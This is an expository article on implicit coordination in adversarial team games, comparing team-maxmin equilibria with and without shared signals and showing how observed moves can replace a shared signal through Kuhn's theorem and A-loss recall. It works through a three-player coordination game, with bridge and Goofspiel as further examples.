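# Implicit coordination through observed histories in perfectly and partially observable team games

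## Teams, histories and what players can see

In an adversarial team game, two or more players with identical payoffs face an opponent who loses whatever they gain. The usual example is the card play in bridge, where two defenders try to keep the declarer from winning as many tricks as the declarer has contracted for. The declarer's partner lays their hand, the "dummy", face up on the table and makes no decisions. The defenders may discuss their methods freely before the game, but once play starts they can communicate only through the cards they play, which the declarer also sees. Farina, Celli and colleagues list other examples in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, including poker players who secretly share their winnings and bidders who collude in an auction where the law forbids them to communicate.

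Teammates who cannot talk may still be able to coordinate if each one sees and remembers the others' moves and reacts to them. This is called implicit coordination, and it uses no messages or shared random draws. It works in some games and fails in others, depending largely on which moves the players can see.

### The game tree

Game theorists model a game of this kind as a tree. At each node, one player chooses among the available actions, and each action leads to a new node. Play ends at the leaves, which have payoffs attached. Random events are moves by a special player called chance, who picks actions with fixed, known probabilities. In bridge, chance moves first by dealing the cards. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) model both bridge defence and collusion at poker this way in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*.

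A **history** is the sequence of moves made so far in one play of the game, including chance moves. In bridge it is the deal followed by every card played, in order. Exactly one history leads to each node, so "history" and "node" are often used interchangeably.

No player knows the whole history, because no player sees all the hands. An **information set** is a group of histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Suppose the defenders are West and East, and West leads to the first trick. When East's turn comes, East can see their own thirteen cards, the dummy's thirteen and the card West led. The other 25 cards could be divided between West and the declarer in 5,200,300 ways. Leaving aside the earlier bidding, each of these is a different history, and together they form a single information set for East. East has to choose by the same rule in all of them.

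A strategy therefore assigns choices to information sets rather than to individual histories. The simplest kind is a plan, which lists one action for every information set the player might face. A **joint plan** contains one plan for each team member. For the defenders, it might have West lead a high heart from certain holdings and East, on seeing a high heart, lead hearts again at the first chance. The number of plans grows quickly with the number of information sets. A player with twenty information sets and two actions at each already has more than a million plans.

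### Drawing alone and drawing together

Teams often want to be unpredictable, and they can randomise in two ways. With **independent strategies**, each player randomises alone at each information set. For example, East, holding two equally useful cards, tosses a private coin to pick one. Game theorists call these behavioural strategies, and machine-learning researchers call them decentralised policies. Teammates can choose their probabilities together but must draw their actions independently (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017, *Team-maxmin equilibrium*).

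The alternative is a **shared signal**, a random draw made before play that all teammates know and the opponent does not. In *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) describes a team that writes several joint plans, puts each in its own envelope, and picks one envelope at random just before the game. The members do not have to meet for the draw if they can all read the same clock, because each can feed the time into the same random number generator and get the same envelope. For the defenders, one coin toss hidden from the declarer would be enough.

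Private coins cannot always replace a common one. Suppose West and East must each choose to keep hearts or spades before seeing the other's choice, and want to both keep hearts half the time and both keep spades the other half. They can do this by flipping one common coin. If they use private coins instead, and West picks hearts with probability $p$ and East with probability $q$, they mismatch with probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. This is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, so neither player is randomising.

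### Why an opponent makes randomising necessary

A team with no opponent never needs any of this. Let $u(\sigma)$ be the team's expected payoff from joint plan $\sigma$, averaged over the moves of chance, and let the team pick $\sigma$ with probability $\mu(\sigma)$. Its expected payoff is

$$\sum_\sigma \mu(\sigma)\,u(\sigma),$$

a weighted average, and no average exceeds its largest term. So the best single joint plan does at least as well as any lottery over joint plans. Independent strategies are no exception, since separate coin tosses also amount to a lottery over joint plans (provided no player can meet the same information set twice in one play). The argument needs only that expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, a property that Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, state for games of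 this kind in general.

An opponent changes the sum, because the opponent chooses a reply after working out what the team tends to do. The usual yardstick is the **worst-case payoff**, the team's expected payoff against an opponent who knows its strategy and replies as well as possible:

$$V(\mu)=\min_y \sum_\sigma \mu(\sigma)\,u(\sigma,y),$$

where $y$ ranges over the opponent's strategies. The opponent knows the probabilities, though not how the draw came out. For the defenders, $V$ is what they can expect against a perfect declarer who has read their notes but has not seen their coin.

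Suppose a team has two joint plans and its opponent has two replies. The first plan earns 1 against the first reply and 0 against the second, and the second plan earns the reverse. If the team always plays the same plan, its worst-case payoff is 0, because the opponent can pick the reply that beats it. If the team chooses between the plans with equal probability, it earns 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. Randomising helps because the opponent must choose one reply for both plans.

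A team with no opponent has a best plan that doesn't require randomising, but its members may not find it. Two joint plans may be equally good, and players who each aim at a different one end up with neither. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that treating a common-payoff game as one big decision over joint actions preserves the best value but loses the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on one, but agents that learn separately don't have that chance.

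### Three levels of communication

In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2018) classify teams by when their members can communicate and assign an equilibrium concept to each case.

| Team communication | What the members have | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | Independent strategies | Team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) |
| Before play only | Independent strategies and a shared signal | Team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation or coordination device (TMECor) |
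| Before and during play | A private channel throughout | Team-maxmin equilibrium with a communication device (TMECom) |

The word "none" needs care. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, credits the idea of TME to Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller, who introduced it in 1997, and in his account of their model the members do communicate before play. They agree on strategies. What they lack is a common random draw. Under TME the team looks for the independent strategies that, in Iimura's phrase, set the "highest floor" under its payoff. For a team of two,

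$$v_{\text{TME}}=\max_{x_1,x_2}\ \min_y\ u(x_1,x_2,y),$$

with $x_1$ and $x_2$ the members' independent strategies. Von Stengel and Koller also showed that TME gives the team the highest payoff of any Nash equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating alone. Farina warns against leaning too hard on the word "equilibrium" all the same: with independent strategies, a team that has to commit first can do strictly worse than one that replies to a committed opponent. In two-player zero-sum games that order makes no difference.

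TMECor replaces the pair $x_1,x_2$ by a lottery $\mu$ over joint plans, so that

$$v_{\text{TMECor}}=\max_\mu V(\mu).$$

The "Cor" first stood for "correlation". Later papers mostly use "coordination device" but keep the acronym. Researchers place the bridge defenders here because they can prepare freely but cannot speak during the hand.

For TMECom, Celli and Gatti imagine a mediator. During play, each team member tells the mediator what they know, and the mediator recommends the next action. West and East would in effect tell each other their cards, so the team becomes one player holding both hands.

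A team can always ignore extra communication, so $v_{\text{TMECom}}\ge v_{\text{TMECor}}\ge v_{\text{TME}}$. Implicit coordination is the value that a team without a signal recovers by watching moves. It is possible even when teammates use independent strategies. East randomises alone, but East's information set includes the card West played, so East's probabilities can depend on that card and the two players' actions can be far from independent.

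### The claim of 2019

In *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to play as a team and argued mainly that teammates need a shared signal. As a partial exception, they wrote that conditioning policies (strategies, in machine learning) on observed histories "allows for some sort of implicit coordination in perfectly observable games", which they define as games where each player observes and remembers the other players' actions. They added that this does not hold under partial observability, which is the usual case in practice.

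Celli and colleagues claim that teams can coordinate to some extent when players see each other's moves, but they leave open how much. They offer no proof, only an observation about a small three-player poker game, where letting policies depend on the history of play was usually enough for some coordination and a shared signal still helped. In the same introduction, they also say that, even in simple settings, a team cannot reach the best coordinated strategy without a signal.

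A player may be unable to tell histories apart because chance has given someone private information, such as a hand of cards, or because the player cannot see some of the other players' actions. A game is **perfectly observable** when the first reason is the only one. Bridge card play qualifies because every card is played face up and only the deal is hidden. If one player could discard face down, the game would be **partially observable**. The definition covers all players, including the opponent, so the declarer sees the same cards played as East does.

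Simultaneous moves count as hidden moves under this definition, because a game tree must place one before the other, and whoever moves second acts without seeing the first move. The coordination game, in which teammates and opponent all choose at once, is therefore partially observable. Game theorists also use a related term, "games with observed actions", which allows simultaneous moves. In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025), for instance, it covers games where players see everything done in earlier stages but may move at the same time within a stage. A game with a single simultaneous stage qualifies because it has no earlier stages.

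### Perfect information, perfect recall and hidden states

Three other notions sound like perfect observability and mean something different.

*Perfect information* means that every information set contains exactly one history, so nothing is hidden. Bridge would have it if everyone played with their cards on the table. Coordination is then no problem, because one can find the best action at each node by working backwards from the last moves. Celli and Gatti note that the three team values are equal in this case. Perfect observability is much weaker, because the cards stay hidden.

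Carminati and colleagues define a player as having *perfect recall* if all histories in each of the player's information sets share the same record of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. Such a player remembers everything they have seen and done, but may have seen very little. In the coordination game, for example, every player has perfect recall, but none sees another player's move.

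A team can lack perfect recall even when each of its members has it. A team coordinator is an imaginary single player who makes all the team's moves but knows at each point only what the member then moving knows. On West's turn the coordinator knows West's cards, but by East's turn it has forgotten them and knows East's instead. Under Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can do as well by making private random draws during play as by making one draw in advance. The theorem therefore applies to West and East separately but not to the pair.

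The coordinator forgets different things in different games. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) say that a team has symmetric observability when the coordinator forgets nothing except, possibly, its own actions. This condition does not match the distinction Celli and colleagues drew in 2019 between perfectly and partially observable games. The coordination game is partially observable but meets the condition, because it has no private cards and the coordinator forgets only its own first move. Bridge does not meet it, although it is perfectly observable, because the defenders hold different hands.

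In machine learning, *partial observability* usually means that an agent's observation may reveal only part of the state it is in. Celli and colleagues also use the phrase this way when they summarize reinforcement learning, shortly before they define perfectly observable games. Bridge is partially observable in the machine-learning sense because nobody sees the full deal, but it is perfectly observable by Celli and colleagues' definition.

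Garrido-Merchán connects the two vocabularies at one point by observing that the information set of a player with perfect recall picks out the same situations as an agent's action-observation history, the record of what it has seen and done. Conditioning a policy on that record is therefore the same as playing a strategy defined on information sets. A network that receives only the latest observation cannot react to a teammate's earlier move that is no longer in view, even in a perfectly observable game.

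## The coordination game under four observation rules

The coordination game has no cards or other chance moves, so it is easy to solve by hand. Two teammates, Ann and Bob, and their opponent each choose left or right. The team earns $K$ if Ann and Bob both match the opponent's choice, and nothing otherwise. From here on, $K$ is 100, as in the experiments of Celli and colleagues.

The three players' choices can combine in eight ways, and the team is paid only when all three choose left or all three choose right. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, study the same game from the opponent's side as a three-person Matching Pennies, named after the two-player game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The four versions below have the same players, choices and payoffs, and differ only in who sees whose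 move before choosing.

### Nobody sees anything

Celli and colleagues use this version, in which all three players in effect choose at once.

Suppose Ann chooses left with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, each randomising alone. If the opponent goes left, the team earns $K$ with probability $pq$. If the opponent goes right, it earns $K$ with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. An opponent who knows $p$ and $q$ picks whichever side is worse for the team, so the team's worst-case payoff is

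$$K\,\min\{\,pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\,\}.$$

If Ann and Bob both lean left, with $p=q=0.6$, they earn 36 on average against an opponent who goes left and 16 against one who goes right, so they are guaranteed 16 on average. If they lean opposite ways, with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, they average 9 against either choice.

The most they can guarantee follows from an inequality that holds for all probabilities $p$ and $q$:

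$$\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\ \le\ 1.$$

The proof uses the fact that the geometric mean of two non-negative numbers never exceeds their average. So $\sqrt{pq}$ is at most $(p+q)/2$, and $\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$ is at most $(2-p-q)/2$. These bounds add up to 1, so the sum of the two square roots is at most 1, with equality only if $p=q$.

Suppose the team can guarantee $v$. Then $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$ are both at least $v/K$, so the left side of the inequality is at least $2\sqrt{v/K}$. That gives $2\sqrt{v/K}\le 1$, or $v\le K/4$. Ann and Bob reach this limit by each tossing a fair coin, and no other pair of independent strategies does. The TME value is therefore 25. Basilico and colleagues get the same number from the symmetry of the game, but the inequality also works when the payoffs are unequal.

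With two fair private coins, Ann and Bob choose different sides half the time, and then they lose whatever the opponent does.

Separate learners could end up with even less than 25. Basilico and colleagues point out that the game also has Nash equilibria in which the team earns nothing. Suppose Ann and Bob always go right and the opponent always goes left. Neither Ann nor Bob gains by switching alone, because the team scores only when both match the opponent. The opponent already loses nothing, so all three can stay there indefinitely.

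The order of commitment matters here, as Farina warned. If Ann and Bob must choose $p$ and $q$ before the opponent replies, they get 25. If the opponent must choose a probability first, the opponent's best choice is a fair coin, and Ann and Bob can get 50 by both going left. The minimax theorem rules out such a gap in two-player zero-sum games. Carminati and colleagues explain that the theorem needs a convex set of strategies, meaning one that contains every average of its members, and that independent strategies don't form one. "Both left" and "both right" are each independent strategies, but their half-and-half average is not, because it requires Ann and Bob to switch sides together.

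With a shared signal, Ann and Bob can play that average. They look at one fair coin before play, and both go left on heads and right on tails. They never mismatch each other, and they match the opponent half the time whichever side the opponent takes, so they guarantee $K/2=50$.

Ann and Bob cannot guarantee more than 50. If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, they earn nothing when they choose different sides, and they match the opponent with probability 1/2 when they choose the same side. Either way they average at most 50, and they can do no better against an opponent who plays a best response. This bound holds however Ann and Bob choose, as long as they don't know the opponent's move. Even a private telephone line between them would leave the value at 50, so TMECor and TMECom have the same value here.

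### Bob sees Ann's move

Suppose now that Ann chooses first and Bob sees her choice, while the opponent still sees nothing. Ann tosses a private coin to choose left or right, and Bob copies her. They always choose the same side, each side comes up half the time, and the opponent cannot tell which side they chose. The team therefore guarantees 50 without any signal agreed before play. It cannot guarantee more, because the opponent can hold it to 50 by tossing a fair coin.

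Ann and Bob still use independent strategies, since Ann randomises alone and Bob doesn't randomise at all. But Bob can now tell more situations apart. When he saw nothing, he had one information set and two plans, left or right. Now he has an information set for each of Ann's two moves, which gives him four plans: always left, always right, copy Ann, or do the opposite. If he copies Ann, his choice depends on her coin even though he sees only her move.

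Cacciamani and colleagues make the same change to the game when they split Bob's information set according to what Ann did, but only during training. Their agents must later play without the extra information.

Bob's copying helps even when it is imperfect. Suppose he sometimes misreads Ann's move and ends up on her side with probability $c$, whether she went left or right. The team then earns $cK/2$ against either choice of the opponent. At $c=1/2$ Bob's choice is independent of Ann's, and the team earns 25 again. At $c=3/4$ it earns 37.5, which is half of the possible gain over 25.

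Bavly and Peretz measure this kind of dependence by mutual information, which is how much one player's action reveals about the other's. It is 0 bits for two private fair coins and 1 bit for perfect copying. At $c=3/4$ it is only about 0.19 bits, so a fairly weak link between the teammates gives the team half of what a perfect link would add. They also define values of a game that lie between its values for independent play and full correlation, by capping the teammates' mutual information.

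### The opponent also sees Ann's move

Now the opponent also sees Ann's choice before choosing, and everything else stays the same. The opponent picks the other side, so Ann fails to match. Because the team needs both matches, it earns 0 whatever Bob does.

Ann cannot avoid this by randomising, because the opponent now sees which side she ends up taking. A shared signal doesn't help either, because it can only determine which side Ann takes, and the opponent can beat both. Private communication with Bob wouldn't help. All three of the team's values are 0. The team would do better if nobody saw anything, because even independent play would then guarantee 25.

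Bob's view of Ann's move no longer helps the team either. The team would still get 0 if he could not see her move, or if he also saw the opponent's reply.

The result is harsh because Ann's move is both a signal to Bob and half of what the team needs to win. An opponent who sees the signal therefore also learns a choice that affects the payoff. In a game where the early moves have little effect on the payoff, an opponent who watches them does less damage.

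### Everyone sees the opponent's move

Finally, the opponent chooses first, and Ann and Bob both see the choice. They copy it, and the team earns 100 every time. They don't need to randomise, because the opponent has already moved and can't react to them. They don't need to see each other either, because they are both reacting to the same move.

Ann and Bob can both see that move and act on it, so it works like a shared signal. They also learn from it which side is rewarded, whereas a shared coin could at best put them on the same side.

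The team still earns 100 if only Ann sees the opponent's move and Bob sees only Ann's, because Ann can copy the opponent and Bob can copy Ann. It doesn't matter whether the opponent sees Ann's move, since the opponent has already moved. But if Ann sees the opponent's move and Bob sees nothing, the value falls to 50. Ann always matches the opponent, while Bob has to guess. He can guarantee a match half the time by tossing a fair coin, and he can't do better against an opponent who also tosses one. A signal that Ann and Bob drew before play would not help, because it would contain no information about the opponent's move.

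Celli and Gatti make a similar point with a teammate they call a spy, who observes the opponent's move but has only one action available and so cannot signal through play. If a spy joins Ann and Bob, who see nothing themselves, the team guarantees 25 with independent strategies and 50 with a shared signal, the same as without the spy. If the spy can talk to the other two during play, the team guarantees 100. When Ann observes the opponent's move herself, she can pass it on without a private channel only because she has a choice of actions and Bob can see which one she takes.

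### What an observation is worth

The following table gives the team's guaranteed payoff under each rule, with $K=100$.

| Who sees what before choosing | Team's best play | Independent strategies | With a shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anything | Two private fair coins, or one shared coin if there is a signal | 25 ($K/4$) | 50 ($K/2$) |
| Bob sees Ann's move, the opponent does not | Ann tosses a private coin, Bob copies her | 50 ($K/2$) | 50 ($K/2$) |
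| Bob and the opponent both see Ann's move | Anything | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone sees the opponent's move | Both copy the opponent | 100 ($K$) | 100 ($K$) |

The value of an observation depends on who else has it. Letting Bob see Ann's move is worth 25 to the team if the opponent cannot see it, and nothing if the opponent can. The signal is worth 25 when nobody sees anything, and nothing under the other three rules. When only Bob sees Ann's move, the signal gives him nothing he doesn't already have, and when the opponent sees it too, agreement between the teammates doesn't help them.

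Suppose Bob always sees Ann's move and the opponent sees it with probability $r$. The opponent can hold the team to an average of $50(1-r)$ by choosing the opposite side after seeing the move and tossing a fair coin otherwise. Ann and Bob can reach that average if Ann chooses with a private coin toss and Bob copies her, as before. If they could hide Ann's move from both Bob and the opponent, they would guarantee an average of 25, so leaving it visible is better for them only if $r$ is below 1/2.

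Whether observed histories help a team coordinate depends on which moves are hidden and from whom. Celli and colleagues claimed in 2019 that such histories allow some implicit coordination in perfectly observable games but not in partially observable ones. This is right for the version they analysed, where nobody sees anything and the team cannot get more than 25 without a signal, but it is too strong for partially observable games in general. When Bob alone sees Ann's move, the game is partially observable because the opponent acts without seeing it, yet this is the only one of the four versions in which watching a teammate raises the team's payoff.

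Under perfect observability, the team has nothing to coordinate in this game. There are no cards, so if every player sees every earlier move, the game has perfect information. Celli and Gatti noted that in such games the team does equally well with or without communication. Here it earns 100 if the opponent moves first and 0 if Ann does. Observation can make a difference in a perfectly observable game only if chance deals some player private information, as in bridge and poker.

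### Unequal payoffs

The equal game is slightly misleading because a fair coin happens to be the right signal. Celli and colleagues also consider a version in which the team earns $K/2=50$ if all three players go left and $K=100$ if all three go right, again with no player observing anything.

Suppose Ann and Bob have a shared signal that sends both of them left with probability $w$ and both right otherwise. They earn $50w$ on average if the opponent goes left and $100(1-w)$ if the opponent goes right. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $w=2/3$, and the team then gets $K/3$, about 33.3, either way. The team plays the pair worth 50 twice as often as the pair worth 100 because the opponent would rather lose 50 than 100, and would go left if the team played left less often.

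An opponent can limit the team to the same figure by going left with probability 2/3. Each matching pair of choices then earns the team 33.3 on average and mismatched choices earn nothing, so no lottery over them can do better. The TMECor value is therefore exactly $K/3$.

For independent play the inequality from the equal game does the work again. To guarantee $v$, Ann and Bob need $pq\ge 2v/K$ and $(1-p)(1-q)\ge v/K$. Taking square roots and adding gives

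$$\sqrt{\frac{2v}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{v}{K}}\ \le\ 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\ \le\ \frac{K}{(1+\sqrt2)^2}\approx 17.2.$$

The players reach the limit when both go left with probability $2-\sqrt2$, about 0.586. Basilico and colleagues solve the same game with payoffs of 1 and 2, correcting an example from an earlier paper by Hansen and colleagues. They report a value of $6-4\sqrt2$, which gives the 17.2 above when multiplied by 50. Their appendix prints the best probability as $2\sqrt2$, which is greater than 1, but the value they report corresponds to $2-\sqrt2$. They wanted the example because its solution is irrational although every payoff is a whole number. With a shared signal, the best weights are rational, 1/3 and 2/3.

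The same steps work for any positive payoffs, $A$ for the left pair and $B$ for the right:

$$v_{\text{TMECor}}=\frac{AB}{A+B},\qquad v_{\text{TME}}=\frac{AB}{(\sqrt A+\sqrt B)^2}.$$

The first is $1+2\sqrt{AB}/(A+B)$ times the second. That ratio is 2 when the payoffs are equal, about 1.94 when one is double the other, and approaches 1 as one payoff becomes much larger than the other. A signal therefore helps most when the payoffs are equal. Basilico and colleagues proved that the ratio cannot exceed 2 for two teammates with two actions each, in any game with non-negative payoffs where all players choose at once.

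Suppose Ann and Bob both see one fair coin and go left together on one face and right together on the other. They earn 25 on average against an opponent who goes left and 50 against one who goes right, so they guarantee only 25. Celli and colleagues observe that two equally likely signals cannot produce the optimal play here, which puts weight 2/3 on left and 1/3 on right. They add a third equally likely signal, so that Ann and Bob can match these weights exactly by going left on two signals and right on the other.

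| Ann and Bob's strategy | Opponent goes left | Opponent goes right | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fair coins | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Each goes left with probability 0.586, independently | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Two equally likely signals, one pair each | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Three equally likely signals, two of them for left | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Ann and Bob can do slightly better by combining the fair coin with private randomisation. On heads both go left. On tails each independently goes left with probability $2-\sqrt3$, about 0.27, and right otherwise. Some of their choices now mismatch, which lowers their payoff against an opponent who goes right, but that payoff was above the guarantee. Their payoff against an opponent who goes left increases, so the guarantee rises to $100(2-\sqrt3)$, about 26.8, which is the best they can do with one fair coin.

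Celli and colleagues suggest that a reasonable number of equally likely signals could allow good approximations even when the weights are fixed. That holds for this game. With $N$ signals that each fix one pair, the best assignment falls short of $K/3$ by at most $K/(3N)$. Adding signals doesn't always help, since two and four signals both guarantee 25, while five guarantee 30 and any multiple of three guarantees the full 33.3. If the team can choose the weights, as in the method of Cacciamani and colleagues, where the agents learn them, two signals are enough to guarantee 33.3.

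The other observation rules carry over with little change. If Bob sees Ann's move and the opponent does not, Ann can randomise privately, going left with probability 2/3, and Bob can copy her. This earns the team 33.3 without a signal. If the opponent sees Ann's move first, the team still gets 0. If the opponent has to move first in full view, Ann and Bob can match its move every time, but the opponent will go left, so the team gets 50 rather than 100.

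## How a seen move takes the place of a shared signal

When Bob saw Ann's move and the opponent did not, the team did as well with a private coin and a copying rule as with a shared signal. Replacing the signal with an observed move also works in much larger games, and relies on a basic fact about probability.

### One joint draw as two private ones

Suppose Ann and Bob want to choose their moves according to a joint distribution, which gives a probability $P(a,b)$ to each pair of moves. Any such distribution factors into the distribution of Ann's move and the distribution of Bob's move given hers:

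$$P(a,b)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a).$$

Ann can draw her move from $P(a)$ using her own randomness. If Bob sees her move, he can draw his from $P(b\mid a)$ using his own. Their moves then follow the intended joint distribution $P(a,b)$ without a shared random signal.

Copying is the simplest case, but the method works for looser links too. Here the teammates match 70 per cent of the time:

| | Bob left | Bob right |
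|---|---|---|
| Ann left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ann right | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Ann goes left half the time. Bob goes left with probability 0.8 if she went left and 0.4 if she went right. If Bob couldn't see her move, he would have to use the same probability in both cases, and the two players couldn't produce this joint distribution by flipping private coins. When choices are independent, the probabilities of the two matching outcomes have the same product as those of the two mismatching outcomes. Here the products are 0.12 and 0.02.

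The more moves the players have, the more control they gain when Bob sees Ann's move. If Ann has $m$ moves and Bob has $n$, a joint distribution has $mn-1$ free probabilities. If neither player sees the other's move, they control only $(m-1)+(n-1)$ of them. If Bob sees Ann's move, he can choose a separate distribution for each move she might make, so together they control $(m-1)+m(n-1)$, which equals $mn-1$. With thirteen cards each, they control 168 probabilities instead of 24.

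Either teammate can go first, since the distribution also factors into Bob's move and Ann's move given his. A third teammate, Carol, must see both earlier moves, because the last factor is $P(c\mid a,b)$. Suppose Ann picks her move with a fair coin, Bob picks his with a separate coin, and the team wants Carol to match Ann. If Carol sees only Bob's move, she learns nothing about Ann's and can only guess.

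### Drawing a whole plan or drawing move by move

In a longer game, teammates move several times and react to chance and the opponent in between, so they need lotteries over joint plans, not just over pairs of moves. These lotteries are easier to handle if we treat the team as a single imaginary player, the team coordinator, who makes all the team's moves and has all the members' information sets. Independent strategies correspond to a coordinator who makes a separate random draw at each information set, while a shared signal corresponds to one who draws a complete plan before play.

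Carminati and colleagues show that this translation also works in reverse. Any single player with a faulty memory can be turned into a team by giving each information set to a different member, so theorems about players with faulty memory also apply to the corresponding teams.

Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two ways of drawing are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. For every lottery over plans, such a player can randomise separately at each information set and reach each leaf of the tree with the same probability as the lottery does, whatever the other players do.

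Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games*, gives a full proof, which constructs the separate draws from the lottery. Take an action $\alpha$ at some information set. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own earlier actions leads there. Call it $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{m-1}$, and write $\alpha_m$ for $\alpha$ itself. Let $r(\alpha_m)$ be the probability that the lottery picks a plan containing all of $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$. Then let the player choose $\alpha_m$, on reaching the information set, with probability

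$$b(\alpha_m)=\frac{r(\alpha_m)}{r(\alpha_{m-1})},$$

or simply $r(\alpha_1)$ if this is the player's first move. These probabilities add up to 1 at each information set, because every plan that contains the earlier actions picks exactly one action there. (If $r(\alpha_{m-1})$ is zero, the player never gets that far and any choice will do.) Along a path the fractions cancel:

$$b(\alpha_1)\,b(\alpha_2)\cdots b(\alpha_m)=r(\alpha_m).$$

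So the player makes this sequence of moves exactly as often as under the lottery. The probability of the whole play also includes the probabilities of the chance moves and the other players' moves, which are the same in both cases. The converse is easier, because a player can make all the separate draws before the game and write down the results as a plan.

For example, in the coordination game where Bob sees Ann's move, suppose the lottery picks "Ann left, Bob always left" or "Ann right, Bob always right", each with probability 1/2. Then $r$ is 1/2 for Ann going left and 1/2 for both going left, so Bob goes left after her left with probability 1. No plan in the lottery has Ann going right and Bob going left, so after her right he goes left with probability 0. The formula thus replaces the shared draw with a private coin flip by Ann and a rule that Bob copies her move.

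If Bob sees nothing, the construction fails at his move. Ann's left and right moves now lead to the same information set, so there is no single number to divide by. The lottery requires Bob to go left with probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and he can't tell the cases apart. The lecture slides *Games in Extensive Form* use the same example for a single player who forgets the first of two moves. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states the theorem as an "if and only if", so whenever recall is imperfect, some lottery over plans has no equivalent behavior strategy.

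Now suppose that each teammate, on moving, knows what the others did at their earlier moves and everything they knew when they did it. The coordinator then has perfect recall. Every lottery over joint plans has equivalent independent strategies, which do equally well against every reply by the opponent, so

$$v_{\text{TME}}=v_{\text{TMECor}}.$$

A shared signal adds nothing in any perfectly observable game where chance deals private cards only to the opponent, because the histories already give the team everything a signal could. For these games, the 2019 claim by Celli and colleagues is weaker than it could be.

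### A coordinator that forgets only its own moves

When moves are hidden, the coordinator loses perfect recall, but in the coordination game it forgets only its own first move. This is called **A-loss recall**. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) defines it as requiring that, for any two histories in the same information set, the player either took the same actions to reach both or, at some earlier information set, took a different action on the way to each. The player remembers where a move took place but forgets which move it was, as *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) describes it.

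The bridge defenders' coordinator also forgets cards, but chance dealt them, so this loss of memory can't be traced to any of the coordinator's own actions.

Cacciamani and colleagues give Goofspiel as a practical example of a game where the coordinator has A-loss recall. Each player starts with the same set of cards. In each round the players see a prize card and secretly choose one of their own cards as a bid. They reveal their bids together, and the highest bid wins the prize. If Ann and Bob play as a team, neither has a private hand, because everyone knows which cards each player started with and has used. When Bob has to bid, the coordinator has forgotten only Ann's bid in the current round.

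**Inflation** repairs this kind of forgetting by splitting an information set in two. The split is allowed if, for any two histories from different parts, the player acted differently at some earlier information set that both histories pass through. In the coordination game, inflation splits Bob's information set into "Ann went left" and "Ann went right". In a Goofspiel game with thirteen cards each, it splits Bob's information set for a given first prize into thirteen, one for each bid Ann could have made. Repeating this until no further split is possible gives the complete inflation.

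Inflation gives Bob information that he doesn't have in the real game. This changes the problem for independent strategies, and in the coordination game it raises their value from 25 to 50. It makes no difference to lotteries over joint plans, because each plan already fixes what Ann does. If the team picks a plan in which she goes left, play can reach only the "Ann went left" part of Bob's information set, so what the plan has him do in the other part doesn't matter.

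When Bob sees nothing, the team has four joint plans. When he sees Ann's move, it has eight, since she has two moves and he has four rules for responding. But "Ann left, Bob copies her" and "Ann left, Bob always goes left" produce the same play, and the other six plans pair off in the same way. The eight plans therefore produce only four different plays, the same four as when Bob sees nothing. Čermák and colleagues prove that in every game with A-loss recall, splitting the information sets until recall is perfect adds no new plans, if plans that always lead to the same play count as one.

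If Bob knows the joint plan, he already knows Ann's move. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats this in general terms. When recall is imperfect, a strategy can contain information beyond what the player's information sets describe, and adding it to those sets restores perfect recall.

The argument fails if the coordinator forgets a card. Suppose Bob's information set contains both histories where Ann holds a red card and histories where she holds a black one. Chance decides the card, so play can reach either kind under a single plan. Splitting the set by colour would let Bob go left on red and right on black, which no plan in the original game does.

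### Hidden moves with a signal, seen moves without one

Cacciamani and colleagues combine these ideas for games in which the coordinator has A-loss recall, a condition they call symmetric observability. Let $G$ be such a game and $G^*$ the same game with the team's information sets split until the coordinator has perfect recall. In their first theorem, they prove that every TMECor of $G$ corresponds to an ordinary equilibrium between the coordinator and the opponent in $G^*$, and vice versa, with each leaf reached with the same probability under both.

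The proof has three steps. A lottery over the teammates' joint plans in $G$ is the same thing as a lottery over the coordinator's plans. Next, they use a theorem that Kaneko and Kline proved in *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall* (1995): under A-loss recall, complete inflation produces exactly the perfect-recall game $G^*$. Since inflation leaves the effects of lotteries unchanged, the coordinator can achieve the same things with lotteries in $G$ as in $G^*$. Finally, the coordinator has perfect recall in $G^*$, so Kuhn's theorem turns each lottery into separate draws at each information set. In terms of values,

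$$v_{\text{TMECor}}(G)=v_{\text{TMECor}}(G^*)=v_{\text{TME}}(G^*).$$

A team with hidden moves and a shared signal therefore does exactly as well as a team without a signal whose members see each other's moves. In the coordination game, all three values are 50.

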